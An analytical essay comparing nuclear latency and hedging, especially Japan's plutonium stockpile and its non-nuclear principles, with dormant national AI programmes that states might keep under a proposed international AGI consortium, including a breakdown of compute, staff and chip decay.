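# Nuclear latency and hedging as a model for dormant national AI programmes

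## Threshold states, hedging and the proposed AGI consortium

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. Japan is the usual example, since it has a large civilian nuclear industry and no nuclear weapons, but could build one quickly if its government decided to. Political scientists have asked why such states stop short, what they gain by it and what risks they run. The same questions would arise for artificial intelligence if governments ever gave an international consortium the exclusive right to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly all the work that people do. While that right was in force, a state could obey the rule and still maintain a dormant AI programme, meaning researchers, computing power ("compute") and know-how kept ready for when the rule ended or failed.

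The proposed AGI consortium does not exist, and research on nuclear latency has largely developed separately from proposals for such a consortium. The closest published application of the nuclear idea appears to be a 2026 proposal for European "AI latency", which concerns losing access to foreign models, not an international monopoly. Most conclusions about dormant AI programmes drawn from the nuclear record are therefore inferences, and they depend on distinguishing between a few nuclear terms.

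### Capacity and intention

Latency consists of the plants, materials and engineers a state could use to build a weapon. Hedging is a government's policy of keeping open the option to build something that it has promised not to build or that a treaty forbids, without actually building it. A threshold state has enough latency to build a weapon quickly. Breakout is the decision to build the weapon, openly or in secret.

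Breakout time often has a narrow meaning in nuclear policy. The Washington Institute, a research centre on the Middle East, defines it as the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one device, working openly in plants it has already declared. Turning that material into a weapon takes additional time. For AI, it is more useful to measure the time from the decision to the first usable result, because nobody has agreed on an intermediate product equivalent to weapons-grade material. The institute also distinguishes overt breakout from "creep-out" and from "sneak-out", which is production at undeclared sites. It says Iran attempted sneak-out from 1999 to 2003, and perhaps as late as 2009.

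A civilian nuclear industry can bring a state close to a bomb because it can supply fissile material. A weapons programme has to obtain this material, make it into an explosive device, and fit the device to a missile or some other means of delivery. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, reports wide agreement that obtaining the material is by far the hardest step. Two industrial processes supply it, and both have civilian uses. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a weapon, and the same type of centrifuge can do both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel for use in new fuel or a bomb. A state that runs either kind of plant for its power stations has already dealt with the main obstacle. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*,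 estimates that such a state is perhaps just a few months from a bomb.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that civilian material stays in civilian use. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the nuclear-armed parties to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a state can comply in full and still be a few months from a bomb. A state may also withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

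Many states have been in or near that position. Working with nuclear engineers, Fuhrmann identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries since the 1940s. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, define a state as latent if it has an operational plant of either kind. They count 32 such states, compared with only ten that have ever obtained nuclear weapons. These totals are cumulative, so they include states that have since closed their plants. Fuhrmann's list includes laboratory work as well as commercial plants. South Korea has done only laboratory work, and Fuhrmann says it cannot currently make enough material for a single bomb. In 2010 the political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that any general measure of latency was possible, calling it a likely "chimera" (quoted in Shaw 2022, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*). An inventory of dormant AI programmes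 would probably have the same problem. Inspectors could count chips, but the usefulness of the chips would depend on the skill of the people using them.

An enrichment plant also doesn't show whether a government wants the option of building weapons. The Netherlands enriches uranium on a large scale and so is latent on either definition, but its plant would look much the same whether or not anyone in the Dutch government thought of it as a weapons option. In Poland, by contrast, Prime Minister Donald Tusk talked in March 2025 of reaching for "opportunities related to nuclear weapons", although the country had no enrichment or reprocessing.

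Fuhrmann sorts programmes into restrained and unrestrained. A programme is unrestrained when political leaders have decided to develop the bomb, treat it as a high national priority with broad domestic support, and have no intention of turning back. All other programmes count as restrained, even if leaders have shown some interest in nuclear weapons. The test is clear in principle, but outsiders seldom see the decisions it depends on. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates, and many academic studies that followed them, leaned towards alarm because analysts did not seriously consider other motives and so ascribed an intent to build weapons where little or no such desire existed. If analysts made that mistake about enrichment plants, they seem likelier to make it about data centres, which have far more uses.

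### Hedging as a strategy

In the 1960s forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. Levite's 2003 article *Never Say Never Again* set out to explain why they had not appeared. He thought that scholars had paid too little attention to states that held back or reversed course. As part of his explanation, he treated hedging as a national strategy in its own right, between the pursuit of a weapon and "rollback", the abandonment of a programme. He credited restraint mainly to the United States, which he said had created a political climate that encouraged would-be nuclear powers to hold off. He also warned that some of these states might resume weapons development in certain circumstances. If restraint is conditional in this way, an AGI consortium that relied on its members' restraint would need to know what conditions it depended on.

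Vipin Narang tried to identify the conditions in his 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb*. In Shaw's account, the theory classifies states using a short series of questions, starting with whether they face an acute security threat. A state that faces no such threat but develops the relevant technology anyway is a technical hedger, whose stance Narang words as "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". A state that faces such a threat but has a formal security guarantee from a great power is an insurance hedger. It cuts the time it would need to build a bomb and makes plain that it will build one "if X happens", where X is typically the loss of the guarantee.

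Domestic politics determines whether a threatened state with no security guarantor seeks the bomb. If there is no domestic consensus for it, the state practises what Narang calls hard hedging, "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Once a consensus forms, the state stops hedging and pursues the weapon. It may sprint if it is too strong for others to stop, shelter behind a major power that needs its help, or hide the programme.

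MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* lists Narang's examples as Argentina and Brazil for technical hedging, Japan and Germany for insurance hedging, and Sweden and Switzerland for hard hedging. Accounts of the categories vary somewhat. An event summary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) describes technical hedging as the work of fringe elements who want to divert a civilian programme, which is narrower and more sinister than a state keeping up useful technology. Shaw's account is safer to rely on because it quotes the published book.

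Shaw objects that Narang studied only states that had explored the possibility of nuclear weapons. Narang's theory therefore does not cover the majority that never did, including those that invested heavily in nuclear technology. This objection matters more for AI than the wording does, because many states now building data centres have presumably never considered an AGI programme. Narang's scheme could help to classify states that begin to consider one, but it cannot predict which states will.

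### A consortium with the sole right to build AGI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest arrangement. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to train advanced AI models, and a global moratorium would ban all other advanced AI development. The moratorium would apply to training runs above a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10<sup>24</sup> operations (FLOP) for 2023. Signatory states would order cloud-computing providers to block larger runs and would verify one another's enforcement. Later they would also monitor the supply of AI chips, and withhold chips, designs and manufacturing equipment from states that refused to join or broke the rules.

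Hausenloy and colleagues would still allow narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. In one version of the scheme, training runs between a lower and a higher threshold could proceed under national oversight, with reporting and audits, and only runs above the higher threshold would be banned by default. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same consortium alongside a global cap on compute, so that MAGIC would not have to race outside developers.

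The MAGIC paper expressly leaves aside whether governments would agree to this and what laws they would need to enforce it. Hausenloy and colleagues offer only a possible route, in which the United States and a few other countries impose national moratoria that later become the basis of a treaty. They give no end date for the monopoly.

The MAGIC rule leaves a gap similar to the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It forbids training runs above a certain size but leaves in place the chips, data centres and engineers that serve narrow AI. The paper does not discuss latency, though it would probably be widespread under these rules, just as the right to nuclear power left Japan with the means to make plutonium.

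The comparison is weaker for quantities. Physics more or less fixes how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI capability. A data centre that was harmless when the AI treaty began could therefore become sufficient later without any new chips. To address this, Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time. Every few years, states would have to give up computing that they had until then used lawfully, a requirement the nuclear treaty never imposed on reactors.

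*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a looser design, modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. Forethought presents this research note as work in progress and expects its specifics to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

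Forethought wants "at least a short-term monopoly" for this project, but the draft treaty works more like a licensing system than a flat prohibition. Members could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP outside the project if the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so states could lawfully keep far more hardware in use and get far more practice, and their dormant programmes would start much closer to the frontier.

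Non-member countries would not be obliged to comply, but they would have incentives to do so. Those that stayed below the limit and refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members would receive a share of profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that did not would lose all AI-related trade with members.

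Unlike MAGIC, the Forethought treaty contains a date. It is presented as an interim arrangement, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft does not say that the monopoly lapses at that point, so renegotiation could extend it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a fixed term, of 25 years. A hedging state can plan for a known date, whereas under MAGIC it could only guess at one.

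Forethought also comes close to describing latency, though before the consortium exists. It suggests that other democracies could press Washington to share control of AGI by threatening to build up an AGI programme of their own, or by buying as many chips as possible and announcing that they would use them only within an international project. In both cases, they would gain bargaining power from a capability they had not yet used.

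*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quite different kind of multinational project from MAGIC. "Bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too little scale to keep up alone, would pool resources to compete with the United States and China. This would add a frontier developer, whereas MAGIC would remove all but one. The plan includes no exclusive right, moratorium or end date.

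The plan still bears on dormancy because the assets it would build would be a ready-made dormant programme if an exclusive consortium followed. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, and they want bridge powers to combine their data centres and call researchers home. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the plan, since it includes people who left for American laboratories long ago and may not wish to return. They also argue that the effort would leave behind useful assets, including talent, data sets and infrastructure, even if it never reached the frontier, and that acting now "preserves option value".

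As of October 2026, no government has created a body like MAGIC or the one Forethought proposed, and no treaty gives such a body the exclusive right to develop AGI. The plans come from researchers and policy institutes, while companies, most of them American or Chinese, still compete to develop frontier AI.

### Former leaders and states that never led

Under an exclusive consortium, some dormant programmes would belong to states that had led the field and stood down, and others to states that had never trained a leading model but had built up the means to try.

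A former AI leader resembles a nuclear power that has disarmed. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of Fuhrmann's book, describes a 1984 proposal by the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell for the nuclear powers to dismantle their warheads but keep the capacity to rebuild their arsenals. Under his plan, the knowledge that anyone could rearm would discourage attack. The great powers never tried it. Of the ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons, only South Africa no longer has them, having dismantled a small arsenal it built itself. The evidence about disarmed nuclear powers therefore comes from a single state that was never a leading nuclear power.

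A former AI leader may also retain more than a disarmed nuclear power does. A state that has dismantled its warheads would have to build new ones, whereas a trained model is a file, and its former owner could keep a copy. Hausenloy and colleagues call for the nonproliferation of AI models outside the consortium, but they do not say whether companies would have to delete the models they already had. If companies could keep them, a former leader could restart from its last model as well as from its knowledge of how that model was made.

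Who counts as a former leader depends on the design. Under MAGIC, the American and Chinese companies would all have to stop. Under the Forethought plan, the project would hire one or more existing companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and place half of its compute on American soil, so the United States would hardly stand down. The dormant programmes would be those of the companies without a contract and, if Beijing accepted the terms, China's. The other half of the compute would be in the remaining founding states. Leaders of every founding member would hold kill switches for it, but if the arrangement collapsed, the machines would still be on the host's territory.

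A state that never led in AI looks more like Japan, which has the material and the engineers for a bomb but has never assembled one. Such a state has never built the complete system, and it estimates its readiness from tests of the parts. Its position is harder in AI than in nuclear weapons in at least one respect. A 1940s bomb would still work as a weapon today, so a latent nuclear state has a fixed target, while the AI frontier keeps advancing. Abecassis and colleagues project, from data they describe as unreliable, that the hardware cost of a leading training run will rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. An effective moratorium would slow that rise everywhere except inside the consortium, which a state that broke out would have to catch up with.

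The insurance hedger seems to be the closest of Narang's types to this second group, although nobody appears to have applied the typology to a consortium. A middle-sized state might accept the monopoly as long as it received its share of the benefits, but keep a dormant programme in case the consortium broke up, shut it out or fell under one member's control. Its guarantee would be weaker than Japan's. The United States promises to defend Japan against third parties, whereas under Forethought's draft the consortium's members would promise not to use AI against outsiders in good standing, and those same members would be the most able to break that promise.

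## How Japan stays close to a bomb without building one

Japan's capacity to build a bomb grew out of decisions about how to generate electricity. The country has almost no fuel of its own, so since the 1950s its governments have planned to reprocess spent reactor fuel and use the recovered plutonium in reactors. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 restricts this work to peaceful purposes. Under that law, Japan has accumulated far more separated plutonium than any other state without nuclear weapons.

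### Plutonium from the power stations

A reprocessing plant at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo, opened in 1977, and its operator is now dismantling it. Its much larger successor at Rokkasho, in the far north of the main island, has not yet opened. According to Suzuki's *Rokkasho redux* (2023), construction began in 1993 and was first due to finish in 1997, but trials in 2006–2008 revealed technical problems. Jiji Press reports in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) that the completion date had moved 27 times by May 2026. The deadline was then March 2027, and the governor of Aomori, the local prefecture, said the operator would certainly miss it.

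At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, an industry figure cited in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023). The operator currently plans to separate 0.6 tonnes in the second half of the 2027 financial year and 3.2 tonnes a year by 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Rokkasho also has a uranium enrichment plant, so Japan has facilities for both of the processes that can supply material for a bomb. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reports that the regulator has approved plans for upgraded centrifuges at the enrichment plant.

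*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's latest official count, puts Japan's separated plutonium at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Only 9.9 tonnes were in the country. Another 21.7 tonnes were in Britain and 12.8 in France, where Japanese utilities had paid for reprocessing. No Japanese plant separated any plutonium in 2025 and no reactor started burning any, but the domestic stock grew by 1.3 tonnes because plutonium fuel made in France arrived for two reactors at Takahama. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other states without nuclear weapons in the report's comparison, each hold a negligible amount.

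Critics often convert Japan's total plutonium stockpile into a number of warheads. Global Times' *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, an opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper, equates 44.4 tonnes with about 5,500 warheads, or roughly 8 kilograms each. At that rate, the plutonium held in Japan is equivalent to about 1,240 warheads. Even that figure overstates what is ready to use, because 2.2 tonnes of this plutonium is at reactors and research sites, mostly in finished fuel that technicians would have to take apart and process chemically.

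Bomb designers prefer material that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, but fissile isotopes make up about two-thirds of the plutonium in Japan, according to the Cabinet Office. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that reactor-grade plutonium can still make a weapon. It is harder to handle than weapons-grade plutonium, and a simple design would give a less predictable yield.

### Rockets, inspectors and an ally

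A bomb also needs a delivery system, and Japan has civilian versions of much of the technology. Its Epsilon space rocket burns solid fuel, which armed forces favour in missiles because they can store it and launch quickly. The Hayabusa probe returned a capsule through the atmosphere in 2010, which required the same general kind of heat shield as a warhead. Japanese electronics firms make the precise components that a detonation system would require, but none is known to have assembled such a system, and Japan has never tested a nuclear explosive. Fuhrmann calls the common remark that Japan is a screwdriver's turn from a bomb "a bit of an exaggeration".

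Japan accepts inspections at all of its nuclear sites, including those under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. In June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had stayed in peaceful use during 2025. The Cabinet Office reports that the plutonium measured at the reprocessing plants in 2025 was 3.2 kilograms less than the records showed, on a stock of nearly 3.8 tonnes. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Accounting this precise will be harder if Rokkasho ever runs at full capacity, because a one per cent error would then amount to 66 kilograms a year.

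The American promise to defend Japan includes nuclear deterrence, an arrangement known as the nuclear umbrella. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States also consents in advance to Japan's reprocessing of American-supplied nuclear material, but it could demand the material back if Japan exploded a nuclear device. A Japanese bomb would therefore endanger the fuel supply for Japan's nuclear power stations as well as the alliance.

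The final element is political. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed the principles in a 1971 resolution but never made them law. Japanese governments have maintained since the 1950s that the constitution does not forbid nuclear weapons kept strictly for self-defence.

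### What officials wrote and said about the option

Soon after Sato's announcement, the cabinet's intelligence office commissioned a secret study from a group of academics. They delivered one part in 1968, on technology and cost, and another in 1970, on strategy and diplomacy. They found that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs without great technical difficulty, but advised against doing so because an arsenal would alarm Japan's neighbours, isolate the country and fail to protect a population crowded into a few cities from a larger nuclear power. Yuri Kase's 2001 article *The Costs and Benefits of Japan's Nuclearization* is the main account in English. The study is evidence of restraint, but also evidence that the government wanted to know its options before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

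A Foreign Ministry planning paper of September 1969 is the strongest evidence of hedging. Ministry planners accepted that Japan would not have nuclear weapons for the time being, but wrote that it should take care "not to restrict the economic and technological potential to produce nuclear weapons", in the translation given by Global Times. The newspaper calls this an undeclared fourth principle, which goes beyond the evidence, because the paper was not a cabinet decision and does not show that anyone chose a reactor or sized a plant to suit a bomb. It does show that officials responsible for foreign policy valued the option and wanted to protect it.

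Later politicians made the point in public. Fuhrmann quotes two former defence ministers, one who credited Japan's latency with "very great defensive deterrent functions" and another, Shigeru Ishiba, who called it "a tacit nuclear deterrent". Ishiba, who later became prime minister, was speaking in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. He wanted Japan to keep its reactors, so he had a reason to look for more arguments in their favour. Fuhrmann also quotes an unnamed defence ministry official who expected that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, "the process of building nuclear weapons will begin". Even if officials believed such statements, the statements may not deter anyone.

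Newspapers revealed the secret study and the planning paper only in 1994, about 25 years after they were written. An AGI consortium could not wait that long to learn why a member was keeping its researchers together. It would have to infer the member's intentions from its conduct, and Japan's conduct has been consistent with both an energy policy and a nuclear hedge.

### From six months to five years

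Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb differ by a factor of ten. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could do it within a year. Independent analysts' estimates range from under six months to about two years. In December 2006 the *Sankei* newspaper reported on an internal Japanese government study, which estimated that the work would take three to five years and several hundred engineers, and cost 200 to 300 billion yen.

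Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they include. The shortest ones hold only if Japan uses plutonium it has already separated, accepts its poor quality and stops at a first crude device. The government must also have already decided to build a bomb, and the engineers must run into no serious trouble. An estimate of two years allows time for design work, tests of the explosive parts and a warhead that fits on a missile. The American agency was presumably also assuming existing plutonium, since a year would hardly be enough to build a new source of material.

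The officials' 2006 study started from an earlier stage. In its assessment, the existing civilian plants could not supply suitable material, so Japan would first have to expand enrichment or build a different type of reactor and reprocess its fuel. Its end point was a prototype of a small warhead, which is harder to build than a crude device. An intelligence agency also has reason to give a shorter estimate, because it suffers more from a late warning than an early one, while a Japanese government gains by appearing far from a bomb.

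None of these figures includes the time needed to reach a political decision, which might be the longest part. Any estimate for a dormant AI programme would be ambiguous in the same way. Resuming training from a stored model is a much shorter task than building a reliable system from chips alone.

### A deliberate hedge or a by-product

Scholars who agree on Japan's capabilities disagree about why it has them. Samuels and Schoff (2013) argue in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* that Japanese leaders knowingly maintained a hedge, and that its future depends on how far they trust American protection. The 1969 paper fits this interpretation, as does a 2012 amendment that added national security to the aims of the Atomic Energy Basic Act, although the government denied any military purpose. Japan's persistence with Rokkasho, after so many failures and with so little plutonium in use, also looks easier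 to explain if the plant has some value beyond fuel.

Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, offers another explanation for that persistence. So many bodies can block a change in Japanese nuclear policy that it hardly moves in any direction. Utilities, regulators, ministries and prefectures all have a stake in the existing plan, which makes it hard to abandon reprocessing and would make it at least as hard to use the plants to make weapons. At Rokkasho, for example, a 1998 agreement lets Aomori insist that the spent fuel stored there leave the prefecture if the reprocessing project fails. The utilities have nowhere else to put it, so they have a strong reason, unrelated to bombs, to keep the project going.

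Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, put less weight on domestic obstacles. He thought a determined government could overcome the formal barriers, and that reforms giving the prime minister more authority had made a change of course easier. In his view, Japan held back mainly because it still relied on the United States. Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Asia's Latent Nuclear Powers*, also considered a Japanese bomb unlikely as long as American commitments remained credible.

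The by-product account better explains how the fuel cycle began and why its course was slow and expensive. A government that wanted a quick option would hardly have left more than three-quarters of its plutonium in Europe. But a by-product can become a hedge once officials notice its value and decide to protect it, as the Foreign Ministry's planners did. Both accounts may therefore be right about different periods or different parts of the government. Many states' AI capacity would probably develop in the same way. Companies would build data centres for commercial reasons, and a security ministry would later come to regard them as insurance.

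### The three principles in late 2026

The principles came under open review in 2026, as Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government prepared to revise Japan's three main security documents by the end of the year. Before taking office, she had long wanted to change the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country. According to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called in June for a "realistic review" of that ban, and from July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, repeatedly urged debate "without taboo". In October Takaichi told parliament that the government still upheld the principles but that their wording in the documents was open to discussion.

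By November the government was leaning towards an explicit exception. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported a plan to keep all three principles while allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. The plan was modelled on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister. He said that if Japan's security could not be ensured without a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide and then explain itself to the public. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) relayed a Kyodo News report quoting a senior official who wanted the exception stated outright. The final wording depended on talks within the coalition and a decision due by the end of the year.

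Officials also considered deleting a reference to the non-nuclear principles from the preamble to the arms-export rules. UA.News' *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*, which relays *The Japan Times*, quotes a former minister from the ruling party who thought the reaction at home and abroad could outweigh any benefit. Takaichi had meanwhile ruled out joint nuclear missions with American weapons based in Japan, according to MK.ru's *Япония сказала Вашингтону нет по ядерным миссиям* (2026). The report also puts average public support for the principles above 70 per cent, but it names no pollster.

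All of this concerns American weapons. The promises not to possess or produce nuclear weapons, which bear on Japan's own capacity, were not up for revision. An exception for emergencies could even make a Japanese bomb less appealing by making the American nuclear umbrella more visible. *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026), however, reports that a Chinese expert saw the move as an attempt to dismantle Japan's postwar restrictions. That reaction matters whether or not it is fair, because a threshold state depends on how its rivals interpret its restraint.

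The debate about submarines may affect latency more. *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Kyodo News report that the government would begin to consider nuclear-powered submarines and reach an early conclusion. Nearly 47,000 people signed a petition against the idea. Standard IAEA agreements allow a state to take nuclear material out of routine inspection for use in naval reactors, so a submarine programme could give Japan its first lawful reason to do this.

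### Conditions that an AI programme would have to meet

Japan has been able to separate plutonium for almost fifty years without building a bomb. Five conditions were present for most of that time: a real civilian use, open inspection, a protector, domestic opposition and a legal commitment. One country's history cannot establish which mattered most, but some of them weakened over the period, which offers a few clues.

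Civilian use is the condition that has varied most. After Fukushima, Japan ran no reactors for almost two years, and it kept its plutonium without moving towards a weapon. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) records that fifteen reactors had restarted by 2026, and nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a repost from *The Japan Times*, describes plans to replace as many as 14 by the 2050s. The case for reprocessing is much weaker than the case for reactors. For AI, the test is whether a state would pay for the same chips and staff if the ban on AGI development were permanent. Most data centres would pass easily, but a team that exists to rehearse very large training runs might not. Since the hardware would nearly always pass, this condition would reassure other states less than it does in the nuclear case.

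Inspection worked in Japan because plutonium has mass, so any missing material creates a mismatch between the records and the measured stock. Inspectors of a dormant AI programme could count chips in much the same way, but nothing goes missing when a model is copied, and an idle chip looks the same whether or not it ran a forbidden job last month. For inspection to work, outsiders would need to be able to confirm each year what the machines had computed and to look for undeclared machines.

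Japan's alliance with the United States reduced Japan's need for a bomb and gave it something to lose by building one. For an AI equivalent to do the same, a state with a dormant programme would need a credible promise of access to the consortium's systems and of defence against their misuse, and it would have to expect to lose that promise if it restarted the programme.

Opposition at home is probably the hardest condition to reproduce. Memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made a bomb unpopular in Japan, and many bodies had a say in nuclear policy, which made a secret change of course difficult. AGI has no comparable history, and many voters might welcome a national programme that promised wealth or cures. A dormant programme could also restart in an existing data centre, without a new site or a governor's consent. One could test this condition by asking who outside the cabinet would have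 to know about a restart, and whether any of them could stop it.

Japan's legal commitments overlap. To build a bomb, it would have to violate or amend the 1955 Act, leave or breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, risk its fuel agreement with Washington and abandon two of the three principles. These steps involve different institutions, and most would be hard to hide. A state bound only by a consortium treaty would have to break just one commitment to restart its AI programme. Restraints on a dormant programme should be judged by how many separate commitments a restart would violate, and how many of the other parties could respond by withholding something the state needs.

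## What a dormant AI programme keeps and how fast it decays

Japan's stock of separated plutonium hardly changes in storage. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a government can delay a decision on weapons for decades and still have the material. A dormant AI programme would consist of chips, electricity, engineers, code, data and trained models, and much of this loses value within a few years unless somebody keeps using or replacing it. A state that wanted to keep the option of building AGI would have to keep paying to maintain these assets, or find a lawful activity that would fund them.

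### The European proposal for "AI latency"

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose that Europe keep the means to build a model quickly without building one now, an approach they take from Japan. It is a middle course between two responses to Europe's dependence on American and Chinese models. A fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take a decade, according to an estimate they cite. Adopting foreign systems is cheaper, but leaves Europe with no fallback if a supplier cuts it off.

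The plan has five elements. A flagship programme would develop the skills to adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and to distil them, which means training smaller models on their outputs. Singapore's SEA-LION programme already does something similar, building on Llama and Qwen. Governments would pay for shared data sets and enough domestic computing power for serious model training. They would build a workforce with experience of every stage from data engineering to deployment. Public bodies would buy some open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers, so that they could replace a model in a crisis. The participating countries would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis.

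Ward-Jackson and McBride consider this last element critical. They suggest three triggers: sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation, and a loss of access to models that affects critical sectors. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which the allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Once a trigger occurred, the coalition would expand its work and, if necessary, build a full general-purpose model. The triggers need more work, because diverging regulation, unlike an export ban, has no clear starting date. The coalition would consist of willing countries, each with some national base, such as the company Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in Britain.

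Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan aims for a "good enough" substitute for foreign models when access fails, not AGI. Activating the plan would be lawful in their scenario, but if a treaty gave a consortium the exclusive right to train advanced models, a state that started a large training run would be breaking the treaty. The plan also relies on a steady supply of new open-weight models from elsewhere. Unless the consortium published its own models, that supply would stop, and everyone else would be adapting the last models released before the ban.

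### The stock, item by item

The table applies their list to a state under a consortium that bans large training runs but allows narrow AI. The entries on lawful use are inferences, because no published design contains a full list of what would stay legal.

| Item | Lawful use that would maintain it | Usual owner | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Narrow AI, cloud services, scientific computing | Large cloud companies, with some public supercomputers | Chips fail over several years, and newer ones overtake them sooner |
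| Power supply | The same data centres, or other heavy users | Utilities, grid operators, data-centre companies | Equipment lasts for decades, but other customers may take the capacity |
| Engineers | Narrow AI, safety testing, small training runs | Companies employ most of them | Skill in very large runs fades without practice, at a rate nobody has measured |
| Training code and methods | Training of permitted models | AI developers | Files survive, but new chips require new code, and unwritten methods leave with staff |
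| Data | Search, translation, specialised models | Much of it is public; companies hold the expert-labelled part | Slowly |
| Stored model weights | Narrow applications, if the consortium lets owners keep the files | AI developers; anyone, for open weights | The file does not wear out, but falls behind the consortium's models |

Power supply is probably the easiest item to keep, because a data centre draws on the same connection whatever its machines compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips had the combined performance of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips and needed more than 10 gigawatts. At that average, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s needs roughly 70 megawatts. A state could maintain a connection of that size by letting a cloud company use it.

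### How long the chips last

Estimates of chip life vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes David Bader, a data science professor, as saying that about 9 per cent of graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) fail each year, compared with 5 per cent of ordinary processors. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes the same 9 per cent to a study by Meta, so this may be one estimate reported twice. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a loss of 30 per cent a year. That rate comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, although replacements installed in 2017 did better.

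The difference matters over an exclusive period of several years. If 9 per cent of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, 62 per cent of a cluster still works after five years, compared with about 20 per cent at GATE's rate.

There is also evidence that AI chips last longer. Goedecke, a software engineer, notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Both companies benefit from long estimates, because spreading the cost of a server over more years raises reported profit. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) notes that Amazon lengthened its accounting period for servers from three years to four in 2020, but also argues that GPUs really do last longer than critics claim. Shilov, a hardware journalist,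 reported the lowest estimate, one to three years, from an unnamed Google engineer who also said that using GPUs less would prolong their lives. A dormant cluster doing light work would therefore probably decay more slowly than one that trained large models around the clock.

Chips lose their competitive value well before they fail. Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months, then for inference (running finished models) for about five years. According to Gulf News, Nvidia announced a successor to its Blackwell chip less than a year after launching it and promised 7.5 times the performance. The financial analyst Gil Luria told the newspaper that at this pace chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years.

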